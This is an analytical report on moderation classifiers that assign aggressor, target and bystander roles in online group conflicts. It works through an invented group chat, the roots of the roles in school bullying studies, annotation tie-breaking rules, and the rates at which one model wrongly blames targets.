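# Moderation models that assign blame in group conflicts: how they misattribute roles and what oversight they need

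## What a role-assigning moderation model does

Content moderation is deciding which posts, messages and accounts an online platform keeps, restricts or removes. Platforms do much of this with classifiers, programs that take a piece of text or speech and return a label or a score. A familiar example is the toxicity score. In *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to disrupt a conversation or drive people out of it. They add that researchers commonly model toxicity as a property of a single utterance.

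A role-assigning classifier takes a conflict among several people and labels each person, or each message, with the role of aggressor (the person who attacks), target (the person under attack) or bystander (anyone else present). Some versions split bystanders into defenders, who side with the target, and assistants, who side with the aggressor.

The evidence for a role label, such as aggressor or target, lies mostly outside the message being labeled. An insult that starts a fight can use exactly the same words as one that answers it, in which case the two should get the same toxicity score but opposite role labels. The stakes also differ from those of toxicity scoring, because a role label is a claim about what one person did to another. A platform may rely on that claim to mute the aggressor and offer help to the target. If the classifier swaps the two, the platform punishes the target and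 shields the aggressor.

### An invented group chat

The following exchange is invented. Dean, Carla, Milo, Rosa and Ines play in a mixed five-a-side football team and share a group chat. Carla and Rosa are lesbians, and the whole team knows it. The team has just lost.

Dean starts with "Four goals in ten minutes. Carla is the reason we lose every single week" (message 1). Carla answers, "I was ill. I told everyone on Thursday" (message 2). Dean replies, "Nobody wants you here. Quit, you pathetic waste of space" (message 3). Milo writes, "hahahaha waste of space, I'm dead" (message 4). Carla responds, "Shut your mouth, Dean, you nasty little idiot" (message 5). Rosa writes, "Leave her alone. Us dykes look after our own" (message 6), then adds, "You called her a 'pathetic waste of space' in front of the whole team. Apologise" (message 7). Dean ends with "I make one comment about football and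 I get abused for it. Unbelievable" (message 8). Ines reads all the messages but doesn't post.

Rosa's "dykes" is a reclaimed slur, one that members of the group it was aimed at use among themselves to express pride or closeness.

| Message | Sender and role | Read on its own | Read in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dean, aggressor | Harsh criticism, no swearing | The opening attack |
| 2 | Carla, target | A neutral explanation | An answer to the attack |
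| 3 | Dean, aggressor | Open abuse | The attack gets worse |
| 4 | Milo, assistant | Laughter | Encouragement for Dean |
| 5 | Carla, target | An insult | A defensive reply |
| 6 | Rosa, defender | A slur | Support for Carla, in in-group language |
| 7 | Rosa, defender | An abusive phrase and a demand | A challenge that quotes message 3 |
| 8 | Dean, aggressor | A hurt complaint | The aggressor presents himself as the target |

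The roles a classifier assigns depend heavily on where its input begins. Given only messages 5 to 8, even a careful human reader could conclude that two women had ganged up on Dean, because Carla insults him, Rosa uses a slur and repeats an abusive phrase, and Dean sounds hurt. All the evidence against that reading is in the first four messages. Ines is a different problem because a text classifier has nothing from her to label, yet staying silent is one of the roles in the research these schemes are based on.

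### Where the roles come from

That research began in schools with a 1996 study by the psychologist Christina Salmivalli and colleagues, who examined bullying as a group process among 573 Finnish sixth-graders aged 12 and 13. They assumed that most of a class takes some part when one pupil bullies another. *Bullying als Gruppenphänomen* (Schäfer and Korn, 2004), a German replication, describes the original method. Each pupil rated themselves and every classmate on 49 behaviours. Salmivalli's team grouped the behaviours into five scales (bully, assistant, reinforcer, defender and outsider) and standardised the scores within each class. A pupil's role was the scale on which they scored highest above the class average. Pupils who were above average on none of the scales, or whose top two scores nearly tied, got no role.

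The 1996 study identified victims differently, counting a child as one if at least 30% of classmates named them. This is peer nomination in the strict sense, where pupils pick out the classmates who fit a description. Researchers often use the term for the whole approach, although the 1996 study relied mainly on ratings. Schäfer and Korn used nominations throughout. Their pupils answered questions such as who laughs when somebody gets bullied by writing down classmates' code numbers.

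The 1996 team could give 88% of pupils a role, in these shares:

| Role | Typical behaviour | Share of pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | Starts the bullying and leads it | 8% |
| Assistant | Joins in, following the bully's lead | 7% |
| Reinforcer | Eggs the bully on, for instance by laughing | 20% |
| Defender | Comforts or supports the victim | 17% |
| Outsider | Stays out of it and does nothing | 24% |
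| Victim | Suffers the bullying | 12% |
| No clear role | | 12% |

In that sample, pupils who helped or cheered outnumbered bullies by more than three to one. Milo, who only laughs, would be a reinforcer in this scheme. The sub-roles Huang and colleagues list from computational work include assistants but no separate reinforcers, so he becomes an assistant under that list.

These roles overlap more than a table suggests. Schäfer and Korn studied 104 pupils in four Munich classes and gave 86.5% of them a primary role, close to the Finnish figure, but 67.8% of the pupils also had a secondary role. In their statistical analysis, the bully, assistant and reinforcer questions formed one cluster. They still kept three separate scales because a model with three fitted the answers somewhat better than a model with one. Victims may not distinguish assistants from bullies either. According to *Participants’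 Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds*, a paper from a British trial of an anti-bullying programme, victims see assistants as bullies even though assistants do not start the attack.

The 88% is also partly due to the scoring. Scores are relative to the class, so a pupil can be labelled a bully in a class with hardly any bullying. A much larger German study, *Bullying im Klassenverband*, used nominations from 5,083 pupils and could assign roles to only about 55% of them. The samples and rules differ, so the gap has no single explanation, but anyone who uses these roles should not assume that nearly everyone present in a conflict has one.

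The larger difference from moderation is how much the judges knew. Classmates see each other every school day, and each verdict pools the views of many of them. They also know who is strong and who is weak, which mattered because of how the task defined bullying. Following the Finnish original, Schäfer and Korn told their pupils that bullying means deliberately harming someone again and again, and that a fight or quarrel between two equally strong people does not count. A classifier gets some messages from one channel, perhaps from a single evening, and usually no information about power. Many group conflicts are quarrels between equals and have no bully under the school definition, but a model whose only labels are aggressor, target and bystander has to label someone the aggressor.

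### People with two roles, and witnesses who disagree

Some people both bully and suffer bullying. Researchers call them bully-victims, and how many there are depends on whom one asks.

Guy, Lee and Wolke (2019), in *Comparisons Between Adolescent Bullies, Victims, and Bully-Victims on Perceived Popularity, Social Impact*, asked 2,721 English pupils aged 11 to 16 about their own behaviour and their classmates'. By the pupils' own accounts, 2.2% were only bullies, 21.7% only victims and 6.5% both. By their classmates' nominations, the figures were 13.2%, 12.1% and 5.2%. About three-quarters of the pupils who admitted to bullying also described themselves as victims, while only about 28% of those named as bullies by classmates were also named as victims. When Guy and colleagues merged the two sources, the share of bully-victims rose to 14.3%, partly because they counted any pupil who reported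 being a victim but was named as a bully by classmates. The merged label doesn't show whether such a pupil is a real bully-victim, a bully with a grievance or a victim with a bad reputation.

The overlap can be even larger online. In *Latent Profiles of Peer Attachment and Their Longitudinal Associations with Cyberbullying Perpetration*, a survey published in October 2026, 26.2% of 1,810 Chinese adolescents reported both bullying others online and being bullied online. Of those who reported any bullying, 71.6% also reported being bullied. The threshold was very low, since a single incident of any listed kind counted, but this is less of a drawback for moderation than it would be in a clinic because platforms also act on single incidents. The figures do not show that both happened in the same conflict. They do make a person's record a poor guide to their current role, because many people with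 a history of attacking others will at some point be the target.

Self-reports and peer reports also disagree about who bullies. In *Admitting to bullying others or denying it*, Garandeau, Turunen and colleagues (2024) examined the self-reports of 1,304 Finnish pupils whom classmates had identified as bullies. Of these pupils, 48.1% said they had not bullied anyone in the past few months. A year later, 63.3% of the pupils then identified as bullies said the same. Across the whole sample of 5,908, the correlation between self-reports and peer reports was 0.36 the first time and 0.28 the second, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The cut-off for being identified as a bully was lenient, so some of the pupils who denied bullying may have done little, and Garandeau and colleagues acknowledge that others may have sincerely seen their behaviour as teasing.

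Pupils and their classmates agree no better on who is a victim. The meta-analysis *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity* pooled 20 comparisons between pupils' own reports and their classmates' nominations and found a correlation of 0.35.

Garandeau and colleagues put more trust in the classmates because there are many of them, they see each other daily, and their reports match school disciplinary records better. Guy and colleagues point out that classmates can only report what they see, and much victimisation is hidden from them. Anyone deciding the "true" role in a chat faces the same trade-off. Dean's message 8 is a denial, and the Finnish figures suggest that denials from aggressors are common. But a label based on what the rest of the group thinks would reflect each member's reputation in the group, which would disadvantage an unpopular target.

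Defenders make roles even harder to tell apart. One study in the review *Bystander Roles in Cyberbullying* separated "aggressive defenders" (9.5% of the adolescents), who confront the aggressor and rally others, from defenders who support the victim more quietly (52.2%). Rosa is an aggressive defender, the kind a classifier could most easily mistake for an attacker.

### Why platforms want role labels

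A moderator who knows only that a thread contains abuse still doesn't know whom to help. Huang and colleagues argue that identifying roles lets a platform separate users who need immediate protection from users it should prioritise for enforcement, and also find bystanders whom it might nudge towards a constructive response. They acknowledge that few public datasets carry role labels, some roles are rare, the boundaries between roles are often ambiguous, and a person's role can change as an incident unfolds. They think large language models could help human moderators follow such changes, because the models can process a whole session at once, but should not replace the moderators.

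At least one company, the Boston start-up Modulate, sells something close to this. Its product, ToxMod, monitors voice chat in online games. Modulate's chief executive described it in a December 2021 blog post, *How ToxMod Learned to Listen* (Pappas, 2021). Pappas asks the same question that arises with Carla's message 5, which is whether a player who answers a remark with something toxic is the instigator or was "pulled into responding aggressively" by an earlier comment that was itself out of bounds.

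In this account, ToxMod combines many signals into a risk score. Some concern the people: whether children are present, whether a speaker has a history of bans, and whether the participants are friends or strangers. Others concern the sound of the conversation, such as anger, laughter, interruptions, or a player who goes unusually quiet. The score also takes into account how other participants react. Human moderators at the game studio then decide whether to intervene.

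This is a vendor's description of its own product, and Pappas gives no figure for how often ToxMod picks the wrong instigator. The school research suggests that two of the signals, past offences and laughter, could mislead the model as well as help it. Pappas writes that ToxMod will never flag a player merely for past misbehaviour, but a repeat offence may weigh more heavily than a first one. Many people are both bullies and victims, so some players with a ban on record will be answering an attack when they reoffend. Pappas also offers a group that is "all laughing along" as a sign that a remark did no harm, which is sensible if everyone really is laughing. In the Finnish classes, though, one pupil in five was a reinforcer, a role that typically includes laughing at the victim. Milo's laughter in message 4, for example, makes things worse for Carla.

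Pappas gave another example in GamesIndustry.biz's *Modulate*, an interview from before the release of the game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III. A term may be acceptable within a community, so ToxMod should not flag it there, but it can become a problem when an outsider joins the chat and uses it as an insult. A system that reliably told these uses apart would get Rosa's message 6 right, but the interview contains no test of whether ToxMod does so.

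According to a May 2026 copy of Modulate's product page, *proactive harm detection for real-time conversations*, ToxMod still gives moderators an annotated record of the exchange from which they can see "who instigated things", and the customer's own team decides what action to take. By June 2026, ToxMod ran on the Velma engine and was on sale to both games studios and social platforms, according to Modulate's *Voice intelligence for games & social platforms*.

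It has also operated at scale. *Hearing the Problem*, a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes its introduction in Call of Duty in 2023. Activision, the game's publisher, and Modulate reported that the number of players exposed to severe toxic voice chat fell by about 50% between late August and October of that year, and that 28% more players stayed on in the moderated lobbies. The companies' own figures measure exposure and retention, not how often the system blamed the wrong player. A system could halve exposure and still blame the wrong player in a good share of the cases it caught.

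### The basic measures

Tests of role-assigning classifiers use a few standard measures. Suppose a classifier marks messages 1, 3, 5 and 6 of the invented chat as the aggressor's. Dean, the aggressor, actually wrote messages 1, 3 and 8.

*Precision* is the share of the classifier's "aggressor" labels that are correct, here two of four, or 50%. *Recall* is the share of the aggressor's messages that the classifier labels "aggressor", here two of three, or 67%.

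*F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.57. It would be the same if the two wrong labels had been on Milo's laughter and Carla's remark about being ill, so F1 alone is not enough to tell whether a classifier's mistakes fall on people who were fighting back. Checking for this requires a separate count of wrongful blame, broken down by group.

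*Chance-corrected agreement* measures how much more often two people, or a person and a model, give the same labels than they would by chance. The usual form, Cohen's kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus that chance agreement. The correction matters most when one label is rare. For example, if two annotators each mark 10 out of 100 messages as the aggressor's and only 3 of their picks coincide, they agree on 86 messages. Chance alone would give 82, so kappa is only 0.22.

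In a *matched-pair test*, a tester runs the model on two inputs that differ in one feature and compares the labels. To check the effect of Rosa's slur, the tester would change "dykes" in message 6 to "friends", leave the other seven messages unchanged, and see whether Rosa moves from aggressor to defender. Some models give different answers to identical input, so each version needs several runs before a difference means much. The test works even where people can't agree on the correct label, but it measures only whether the feature changes the outcome, so a model that calls Rosa the aggressor in both versions passes even if that label is wrong.

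## Defining the roles and labelling conversations

Precision and recall measure how well a classifier's labels match labels that people have accepted as correct. Whoever builds the dataset therefore decides what counts as a wrong accusation.

The simplest scheme has two labels. *From Perpetrators' Digital Footprints to Behavioral Communities* (2026) analyses perpetrators in a Bengali corpus of 50,250 texts, each marked as bullying or not bullying, from 37,813 YouTube accounts. An annotator using these labels on Carla's message 5, the insult she throws back at Dean, must either mark it as bullying, which makes Carla a perpetrator in the analysis, or mark it as not bullying, which leaves no record of the insult. To avoid both outcomes, a scheme has to record how hostile a message is separately from which side its author is on.

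### Roles that separate hostility from side

Sikdar, Kilroy and colleagues (2025), in *Network Analysis of Cyberbullying Interactions on Instagram*, used such a scheme. They started with 2,219 Instagram sessions from 2013 to 2015 that earlier researchers had collected. A session is one post with its picture, caption and comments. They kept the 438 sessions that most of the five original annotators had judged to be cyberbullying, which left 35,364 comments.

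Five experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdsourcing site, then labelled each comment. They saw a near replica of the Instagram page and used menus beside the comments to choose whether each one was bullying, what role its author had, how severe it was and what it was about. At the end they named the main victim of the session. Sikdar and colleagues dropped 24 sessions in which the vote for main victim went to "other" and analysed the remaining 414.

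| Label | Meaning | Share of the 414 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | Attacks, harasses, humiliates or threatens others | 98% |
| Bully Assistant | Sees bullying and joins the attack | 26% |
| Aggressive Victim | Is under attack and responds aggressively | 29% |
| Non-Aggressive Victim | Is under attack and ignores it or responds without aggression | 55% |
| Aggressive Defender | Helps the target by going for the attackers | 72% |
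| Non-Aggressive Defender | Confronts a bully calmly, or supports the target | 49% for each of these two sub-types |
| Passive Bystander | Hasn't noticed the bullying, or ignores it | 99% |

In this report's terms, Carla is an aggressive target because of message 5, and Rosa is an aggressive defender. The shares suggest that defenders like Rosa are common in these conflicts. A classifier that treats every hostile comment as an attack would blame at least one defender in most of the sessions.

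The shares count sessions, though, and a single comment is enough for a role to be counted in a session. The 438 labelled sessions averaged about 81 comments each. Annotators had already classed all of them as cyberbullying, so a model trained on them can learn to distinguish roles within a bullying episode, but the data include no quarrels without a bully.

### How a tie becomes a role

Five annotators often disagree about a role, so Sikdar and colleagues settled disagreements in two steps. They first counted the votes on whether a comment was bullying and discarded the annotators in the minority. Then they counted the role votes of the remaining annotators. The role vote was tied on 14,117 comments (40%).

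To break ties on comments judged to be bullying, they chose the role that came first in this order: Aggressive Defender, Aggressive Victim, Bully Assistant, Bully. For other comments, the order was: a defender supporting the victim, a defender addressing the bully, Non-Aggressive Victim, Passive Bystander. They put defenders and victims first to balance the classes, since Bully and Passive Bystander were the most common labels in the data, and not because of who was more likely to be innocent.

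The paper gives no vote counts for individual comments, so the votes below on Carla's message 5 are invented.

| Annotator | Bullying? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Aggressive Victim |
| B | Yes | Aggressive Victim |
| C | Yes | Bully |
| D | Yes | Bully |
| E | No | Non-Aggressive Victim |

Four of the five annotators call the message bullying, so E's vote is dropped. The other four split two against two on Carla's role, and the published order breaks the tie by labelling her an Aggressive Victim. If the order were reversed, the same votes would label her a Bully, and a model trained on the data would learn to attribute replies like hers to an aggressor.

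The procedure also helped to produce this tie. Three of the five annotators thought Carla was the one under attack, but E's vote was lost because E found her reply less objectionable than the others did. Counting the votes first by which side she was on, and only then by how aggressive she was, would have made Carla a target by three votes to two, without a tie-break.

The 40% figure doesn't show how often ties affect who gets the blame, because some ties may be between two kinds of defender. Sikdar and colleagues report that most ties involved two or three roles, but not how many were between an aggressor role and a target or defender role. The shares in the table of roles appear to use the final labels. If so, they also depend on the order used to break ties, and some of the 72% of sessions with an Aggressive Defender have one only because a tied comment was given that label.

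Breaking ties in favour of defenders and targets can also mislabel aggressors. An aggressor who claims to be sticking up for a friend can be labelled a defender. Dean's message 8, the complaint about being abused, contains no abuse, so most annotators would probably mark it as not bullying. The tie order for such comments includes no aggressor role, and a tie between Non-Aggressive Victim and Passive Bystander would label Dean a target.

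### One user with three roles

Sikdar and colleagues print the labels for one short session. The severity score is the majority annotators' average rating, from 1 (mild) to 3 (severe). The main victim is the person who posted the picture.

| Comment | User | Role | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 | Bully | 2.00 |
| 2 | u2 | Bully | 1.00 |
| 3 | u3 | Aggressive Defender | 1.60 |
| 4 | u4 | Aggressive Defender | 1.67 |
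| 5 | u5 | Aggressive Victim | 1.60 |
| 6 | u6 | Bully | 1.80 |
| 7 | u3 | Aggressive Victim | 1.40 |
| 8 | u3 | Non-Aggressive Defender | 1.00 |

User u3 starts as a defender, becomes a target and ends as a calmer defender. The paper's caption gives the third role as Non-Aggressive Victim, which disagrees with the table, but u3 has three roles either way. Severity scores don't help identify the aggressors here, because both defenders and both targets wrote comments that scored higher than u2's bullying. A platform that acted on every comment scoring above 1.3 would catch u3, u4 and u5 but miss u2.

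A platform that restricts accounts eventually has to judge people, and some researchers label users directly. *Understanding Cyberbullying on Instagram and Ask.fm via Social Role Detection* assigns users the roles of victim, bully and victim supporter. In *Harnessing Bullying Traces to Enhance Bullying Participant Role Identification in Multi-Party Chats*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and Villata first mark each message as hateful or not, then use signs of repetition and intention to harm to score the participants and identify the bully and the victim. They report better results than earlier methods for both roles on all their datasets.

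This could go wrong in the football chat. Suppose the first step flags messages 3, 5, 6 and 7, which each contain an insult, a slur or an abusive phrase. Rosa has two flagged messages, while Dean and Carla have one each. Rosa would score highest on repetition alone, so the result depends on how well the measure of intention corrects for that.

Sikdar and colleagues avoid giving each user a single role by treating each combination of user and role as a separate participant, so u3 appears three times in their map of the session. But their annotators did not record whom each comment addressed, so they use rules to assign targets. A bully's comment counts as an attack on every victim already in the session and never as an attack on a defender. They found no loops in which a bully hits back at a defender, and they infer that bullies mostly attack and move on. This inference is weak because their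 rules could not have produced such a loop.

### AMiCA and the opposite rule for doubt

The amount of conversation annotators see matters as much as the list of roles. The Instagram annotators could see a whole page. The AMiCA dataset shows much less of each conversation, but in *Identifying Cyberbullying Roles in Social Media*, Sandoval, Abuhamad and colleagues (2024) knew of no other dataset of adequate size with explicit role labels.

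For *Automatic detection of cyberbullying in social media text*, Van Hee, Jacobs and colleagues (2018) downloaded profiles in April and October 2013 from ASKfm, a site where people ask each other questions, anonymously if they like. They kept 113,698 English posts and 78,387 Dutch ones. They did not search for abusive keywords, so bullying is about as rare in the data as it was on the profiles they sampled. It appears in 4.7% of the English posts and 7.0% of the Dutch ones.

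Trained linguists decided whether each post showed signs of cyberbullying, and gave its author a role only if it did. The roles were harasser, victim, bystander-defender and bystander-assistant. The scheme left out silent bystanders because they were considered too hard to recognise in text. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement on whether a post was bullying was 0.59 for English and 0.69 for Dutch. Their agreement on passages that defend a victim was lower, at 0.45 for English and 0.63 for Dutch.

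Sandoval and colleagues count 3,574 comments by harassers, 1,354 by victims, 424 by defenders and 24 by assistants in the English part. Twenty-four examples are far too few to train a model to recognise someone like Milo, who only laughs along. The examples are also short. Van Hee and colleagues showed annotators the original conversation where they could, but a model trained on AMiCA typically gets one question and one answer, and Sandoval and colleagues say the site's anonymity rules out using much more. A model can learn from these pairs what an immediate answer to an attack looks like, but not how to recognise a fight that began twenty messages earlier or a user who changes sides.

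AMiCA has a single role for targets, whether they plead or hit back, but its labels for parts of a post record the difference. The annotation manual, *Guidelines for the Fine-Grained Analysis of Cyberbullying* (Van Hee, Verhoeven and colleagues, 2015), separates "assertive" from "powerless" self-defence and lets annotators mark the same words as an insult too. In one worked example, a target tells several attackers that they are vastly uglier than she is. The manual codes her as a victim and her words as both self-defence and insult. A developer could therefore find many aggressive targets by looking for victim posts that contain a marked insult.

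When annotators could not tell whether an offensive post came from a harasser or from a victim defending themselves, the manual told them to choose harasser. The annotation menu has no option to mark a label as a guess, so nobody can later count these posts or remove them.

This is the reverse of the Instagram rule. If annotators were torn over Carla's message 5, AMiCA's rule would make her the harasser and the Instagram rule would make her a target. A developer who merged the two datasets would train a model on contradictory labels for the hardest cases.

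The two rules also distort test results. On AMiCA, a model that blames a target in a doubtful case may be marked correct, which makes wrongful blame look rarer than it is. On the Instagram data, a model that correctly identifies a bully in a tied comment may be marked wrong, which can make wrongful blame look more common than it is.

*Enhancing the Identification of Cyberbullying through Participant Roles* (2020) regroups AMiCA's roles, putting harassers and assistants in a "bullying" group and victims and defenders in a "defending" group, before splitting each group into its two roles. It also makes sense to ask annotators which side a person is on before asking for the role. But regrouping does not correct a wrong label. If an unsure annotator labelled a target as a harasser, that person is still in the bullying group.

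### Acted and generated conversations

In role-play datasets, the organisers assign roles before the conversation starts, so nobody has to infer them afterwards. *SynBullying* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2025) uses the English version of one such dataset, in which teenagers acted out ten WhatsApp conversations totalling 2,192 messages. Each teenager played a victim, a bully or a supporter of either. The scenarios included a boy who invites classmates to his ballet performance and a pupil who reports others for bringing cigarettes to school. There are no votes on roles that could tie, and a rude message from the victim is still known to be the victim's.

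Unfortunately, the players behaved as their roles suggested. In *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?*, Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues (2026) ran the chats through ToxicBERT, a classifier that scores toxicity from 0 to 1. Bullies averaged 0.268, their supporters 0.243, the victims' supporters 0.178 and victims 0.055. A model trained on these chats could learn that victims are polite, and would then count Carla's message 5 against her.

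In the chats, the victims' supporters gave commands or made accusations in 19.75% of their messages, compared with 9.05% for the bullies. In message 7, Rosa accuses Dean and tells him to apologise. A model that treated commands and accusations as signs of an aggressor would mislabel defenders like her, even on material this tidy.

SynBullying replaces the teenagers with language models. Kazemi and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama-3.3-70B to write conversations among eleven fictional teenagers, using the same four scenarios as the role-play. The prompt specified one victim, two bullies, four supporters of the victim and four supporters of the bullies. Each model wrote 40 conversations, for a total of 12,030 messages across the three models.

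GPT-4o then labelled every message as harmful or harmless. Kazemi and colleagues tried this labeller on the role-play chats. Of the messages it labelled harmful, human annotators had marked 31% as harmless. The finer labels leave out the category for defence, so no label identifies a defensive reply.

The three models kept the broad pattern, in which bullies are more toxic than victims, but exaggerated how much the roles differ in defensiveness. The victims' supporters apologised or used defensive language in 24.7% of their messages in the role-play, compared with 71.0% in GPT-4o's chats, 80.7% in Llama's and 99.1% in Grok's. Grok's bullies never apologised or defended themselves, so a model trained on its conversations would have almost no chance of learning to recognise a complaint like Dean's message 8, in which the aggressor defends himself. Toxicity rose and fell several times during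 the role-play, but tended to move in the opposite direction in Grok's chats.

The teenagers in the role-play chats were acting, although Kazemi and colleagues call the chats "authentic", so this comparison shows how closely the models imitate acted conversations. The three models it covers are well behind those of December 2026, and newer ones may write differently.

Kazemi and colleagues found generated chats a poor substitute even for acted ones as training data. They trained a small language model, BERT, to detect harmful messages and tested it on role-play chats. Its F1 score was 68.2% after training on other role-play chats, but between 49.0% and 53.4% after training on generated chats alone. Adding Llama's chats to the role-play training data raised the score only to 68.7%. These tests measured harm detection, and role labels depend even more on context. Generated conversations look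 more useful for testing, where a developer can fix every role in advance and change one message at a time.

### What a labelling guide should contain

A guide should let annotators give one message several roles. Sandoval and colleagues propose this after studying AMiCA, and they suggest grading each role from mild to severe. Their example is a comment whose author is both a defender and a harasser. In the Instagram session, u3 might well have been both a defender and a target in comment 7, their second. Annotators should also mark hostility separately from the side a message takes and note whom it addresses, so that Rosa's demand for an apology is recorded as aimed at Dean.

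Annotators need to be able to answer "unclear" and give a reason. They may lack the start of the conversation, in which case a longer extract may help, or the whole conversation may support two readings, which more text will not resolve. The guide also needs a "no aggressor" option for quarrels between equals. If a developer must later use a rule to assign roles in unclear cases, the dataset should flag every label that depended on that rule, so that an auditor can reverse it and see how many aggressors appear or disappear.

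The dataset should keep every annotator's vote, including votes that the final count discards. In the invented vote on message 5, the discarded vote would have settled which side Carla was on. Demographic information about the annotators also helps, because an auditor can use it to check whether annotators from different groups label messages differently, which matters especially for reclaimed slurs. Hamlett, Powell and colleagues (2022) published this information along with their labels in *A Labeled Dataset for Investigating Cyberbullying Content Patterns in Instagram*.

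Finally, annotators should label the episode as well as its messages. They would mark where the conflict starts and ends, read all of it, and then give each participant a role or a sequence of roles, with the messages that support it. The guide should also make them record how much of the conversation they saw, because a model that receives less than they did may have no way of reaching the same answer. For the football chat the two levels of labelling could look like this:

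| Person | Labels for single messages | Label for the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | 1 and 3: aggressor, aimed at Carla; 8: unclear when read alone | Aggressor throughout; presents himself as the target in message 8 |
| Carla | 2: target, not hostile; 5: target, hostile, aimed at Dean | Target, with one defensive reply |
| Milo | 4: assistant, or unclear if the annotator can't see message 3 | Assistant |
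| Rosa | 6: defender, in-group language; 7: defender, hostile, quotes message 3 | Defender |
| Ines | None | Silent bystander, if the platform's records show that she read the chat; otherwise no role |

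## Measuring how often targets are labelled as aggressors

A developer can train a classifier on one part of a labelled dataset and count its mistakes on the rest. Sandoval and colleagues did this with AMiCA and published enough detail to work out how often their classifier labels targets as aggressors. Their best model was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model whose last layers they trained further on AMiCA's comments. Its overall F1 was 83.5%.

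The model labelled each comment as one of AMiCA's four bullying roles (harasser, victim, defender or assistant) or as "bystander other", the label for ordinary comments. It read each comment together with the other half of its question-and-answer pair. Sandoval and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into ten parts, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every comment once.

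| True role | Comments | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harasser | 3,574 | 0.802 | 0.824 | 0.813 |
| Victim | 1,354 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.660 |
| Defender | 424 | 0.727 | 0.639 | 0.680 |
| Assistant | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary comment | 5,000 | 0.916 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

The 83.5% is an average of the five F1 scores, weighted by the number of comments in each category. Harassers' comments and ordinary comments make up 83% of the test, so the average mostly reflects the scores for those two categories. If the victim score had been zero and the other scores had stayed the same, the weighted average would still have been about 75%. The unweighted average of the five scores, known as macro F1, is 61%.

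### Counting the false accusations

The victim row shows that the model missed about a third of the targets' comments, but not which labels it gave them instead. An auditor can find those labels in the confusion matrix, a table that counts the comments for each pairing of true and predicted role. Sandoval and colleagues report two of its cells. The model labelled 23.12% of victim comments as harassers', which is the false-aggressor rate for targets, and 8.22% of harasser comments as victims'.

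The other counts follow from the per-role table, assuming that the two percentages come from the same run.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harasser comments labelled correctly | 0.824 × 3,574 | 2,945 |
| All "harasser" labels | 2,945 ÷ 0.802 | 3,672 |
| False accusations | 3,672 − 2,945 | 727 |
| False accusations against victims | 0.2312 × 1,354 | 313 |
| Victims' share of false accusations | 313 ÷ 727 | 43% |
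| Comments not by harassers | 10,376 − 3,574 | 6,802 |
| Victims' share of those comments | 1,354 ÷ 6,802 | 20% |

Targets wrote a fifth of the comments that could be wrongly labelled as an aggressor's, but more than two-fifths of those that were. The error rate was 23% for targets' 1,354 comments and 7.6% (414 of 5,448) for everyone else's, so a target's comment was three times as likely to be mislabelled this way. Chance alone gives the 23% a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, and the true margin is somewhat wider because errors tend to cluster within conversations.

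The model made the opposite mistake nearly as many times, labelling 294 of 3,574 harasser comments (8.22%) as victim comments. It used the victim label about 1,332 times in all, so a platform that offered help to everyone labelled a victim would have sent 22% of its offers to aggressors. The two counts are close only because AMiCA has far more harasser comments than victim comments. The risk of being assigned the opposite role was much higher for a target's comment, at roughly one in four, than for an aggressor's, at roughly one in twelve.

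The published figures give only a wide range for how often the model labels defenders as harassers. It mislabelled 153 of the defenders' 424 comments, and anywhere from none to all of those could have been labelled "harasser", so the false-aggressor rate for defenders is between 0% and 36%. Anyone buying or approving a role-assigning classifier should ask for the full confusion matrix, in counts.

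### Why the model gets targets wrong

Sandoval and colleagues attribute the confusion to targets who defend themselves in aggressive language, sometimes by copying the aggressor's words. In one of their examples, a user taunts another about claiming not to be a virgin, and the other replies with a crude remark built on the same phrases. The model labelled the user who started the exchange as the victim and the one who replied as the harasser. They write that even a human familiar with the subject would find it hard to be sure who the victim is in such exchanges.

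Aggression can't be the whole explanation, though. In another of their examples, the annotators labelled the question "come visit me" as harassment and the answer "busy" as the victim's. The model labelled the question as an ordinary comment and the answer as the harasser's, although "busy" isn't hostile. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that the exact reason for the model's difficulties remains unclear.

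AMiCA's rule of choosing "harasser" in doubtful cases may contribute too. A model trained on those labels could choose "harasser" when its input includes too little of the conversation to identify a target, even if the annotators had seen enough to do so.

### Precision at the natural rate

The test contained far fewer ordinary comments than the site did. AMiCA's English part has 117,126 of them, and Sandoval and colleagues randomly sampled 5,000 so that they would not swamp the other classes. That is reasonable for training, but it makes precision look much better than it would be in use. With about 23 times as many ordinary comments, the model would make about 23 times as many mistakes on them, while the number of real aggressors to find would stay the same.

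Correcting for this requires the number of ordinary comments that the model labelled "harasser". The paper doesn't give that number, but it must be between 237 and 414. Of the 727 comments that the model wrongly labelled "harasser", 313 were victims' comments, and the other 414 were defender, assistant or ordinary comments. The model mislabelled only 153 defender comments and 24 assistant comments, so these make up at most 177 of the 414, and at least 237 were ordinary comments.

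| | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comments labelled "harasser" in the test | 237 | 414 |
| The same, multiplied by 117,126 ÷ 5,000 | 5,552 | 9,698 |
| Other false accusations | 490 | 313 |
| All false accusations | 6,042 | 10,011 |
| Correct "harasser" labels | 2,945 | 2,945 |
| Precision | 33% | 23% |

So precision falls from 80% in the test to a third at best. Per 10,000 comments, the best case is about 240 correct accusations and 493 false ones.

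This result assumes that the 5,000 sampled comments are typical of the rest and that the model runs unchanged on everything people write. A stricter cut-off would raise precision but miss more aggressors. The result also depends on how common bullying is, and AMiCA's rate comes from one question-and-answer site in 2013.

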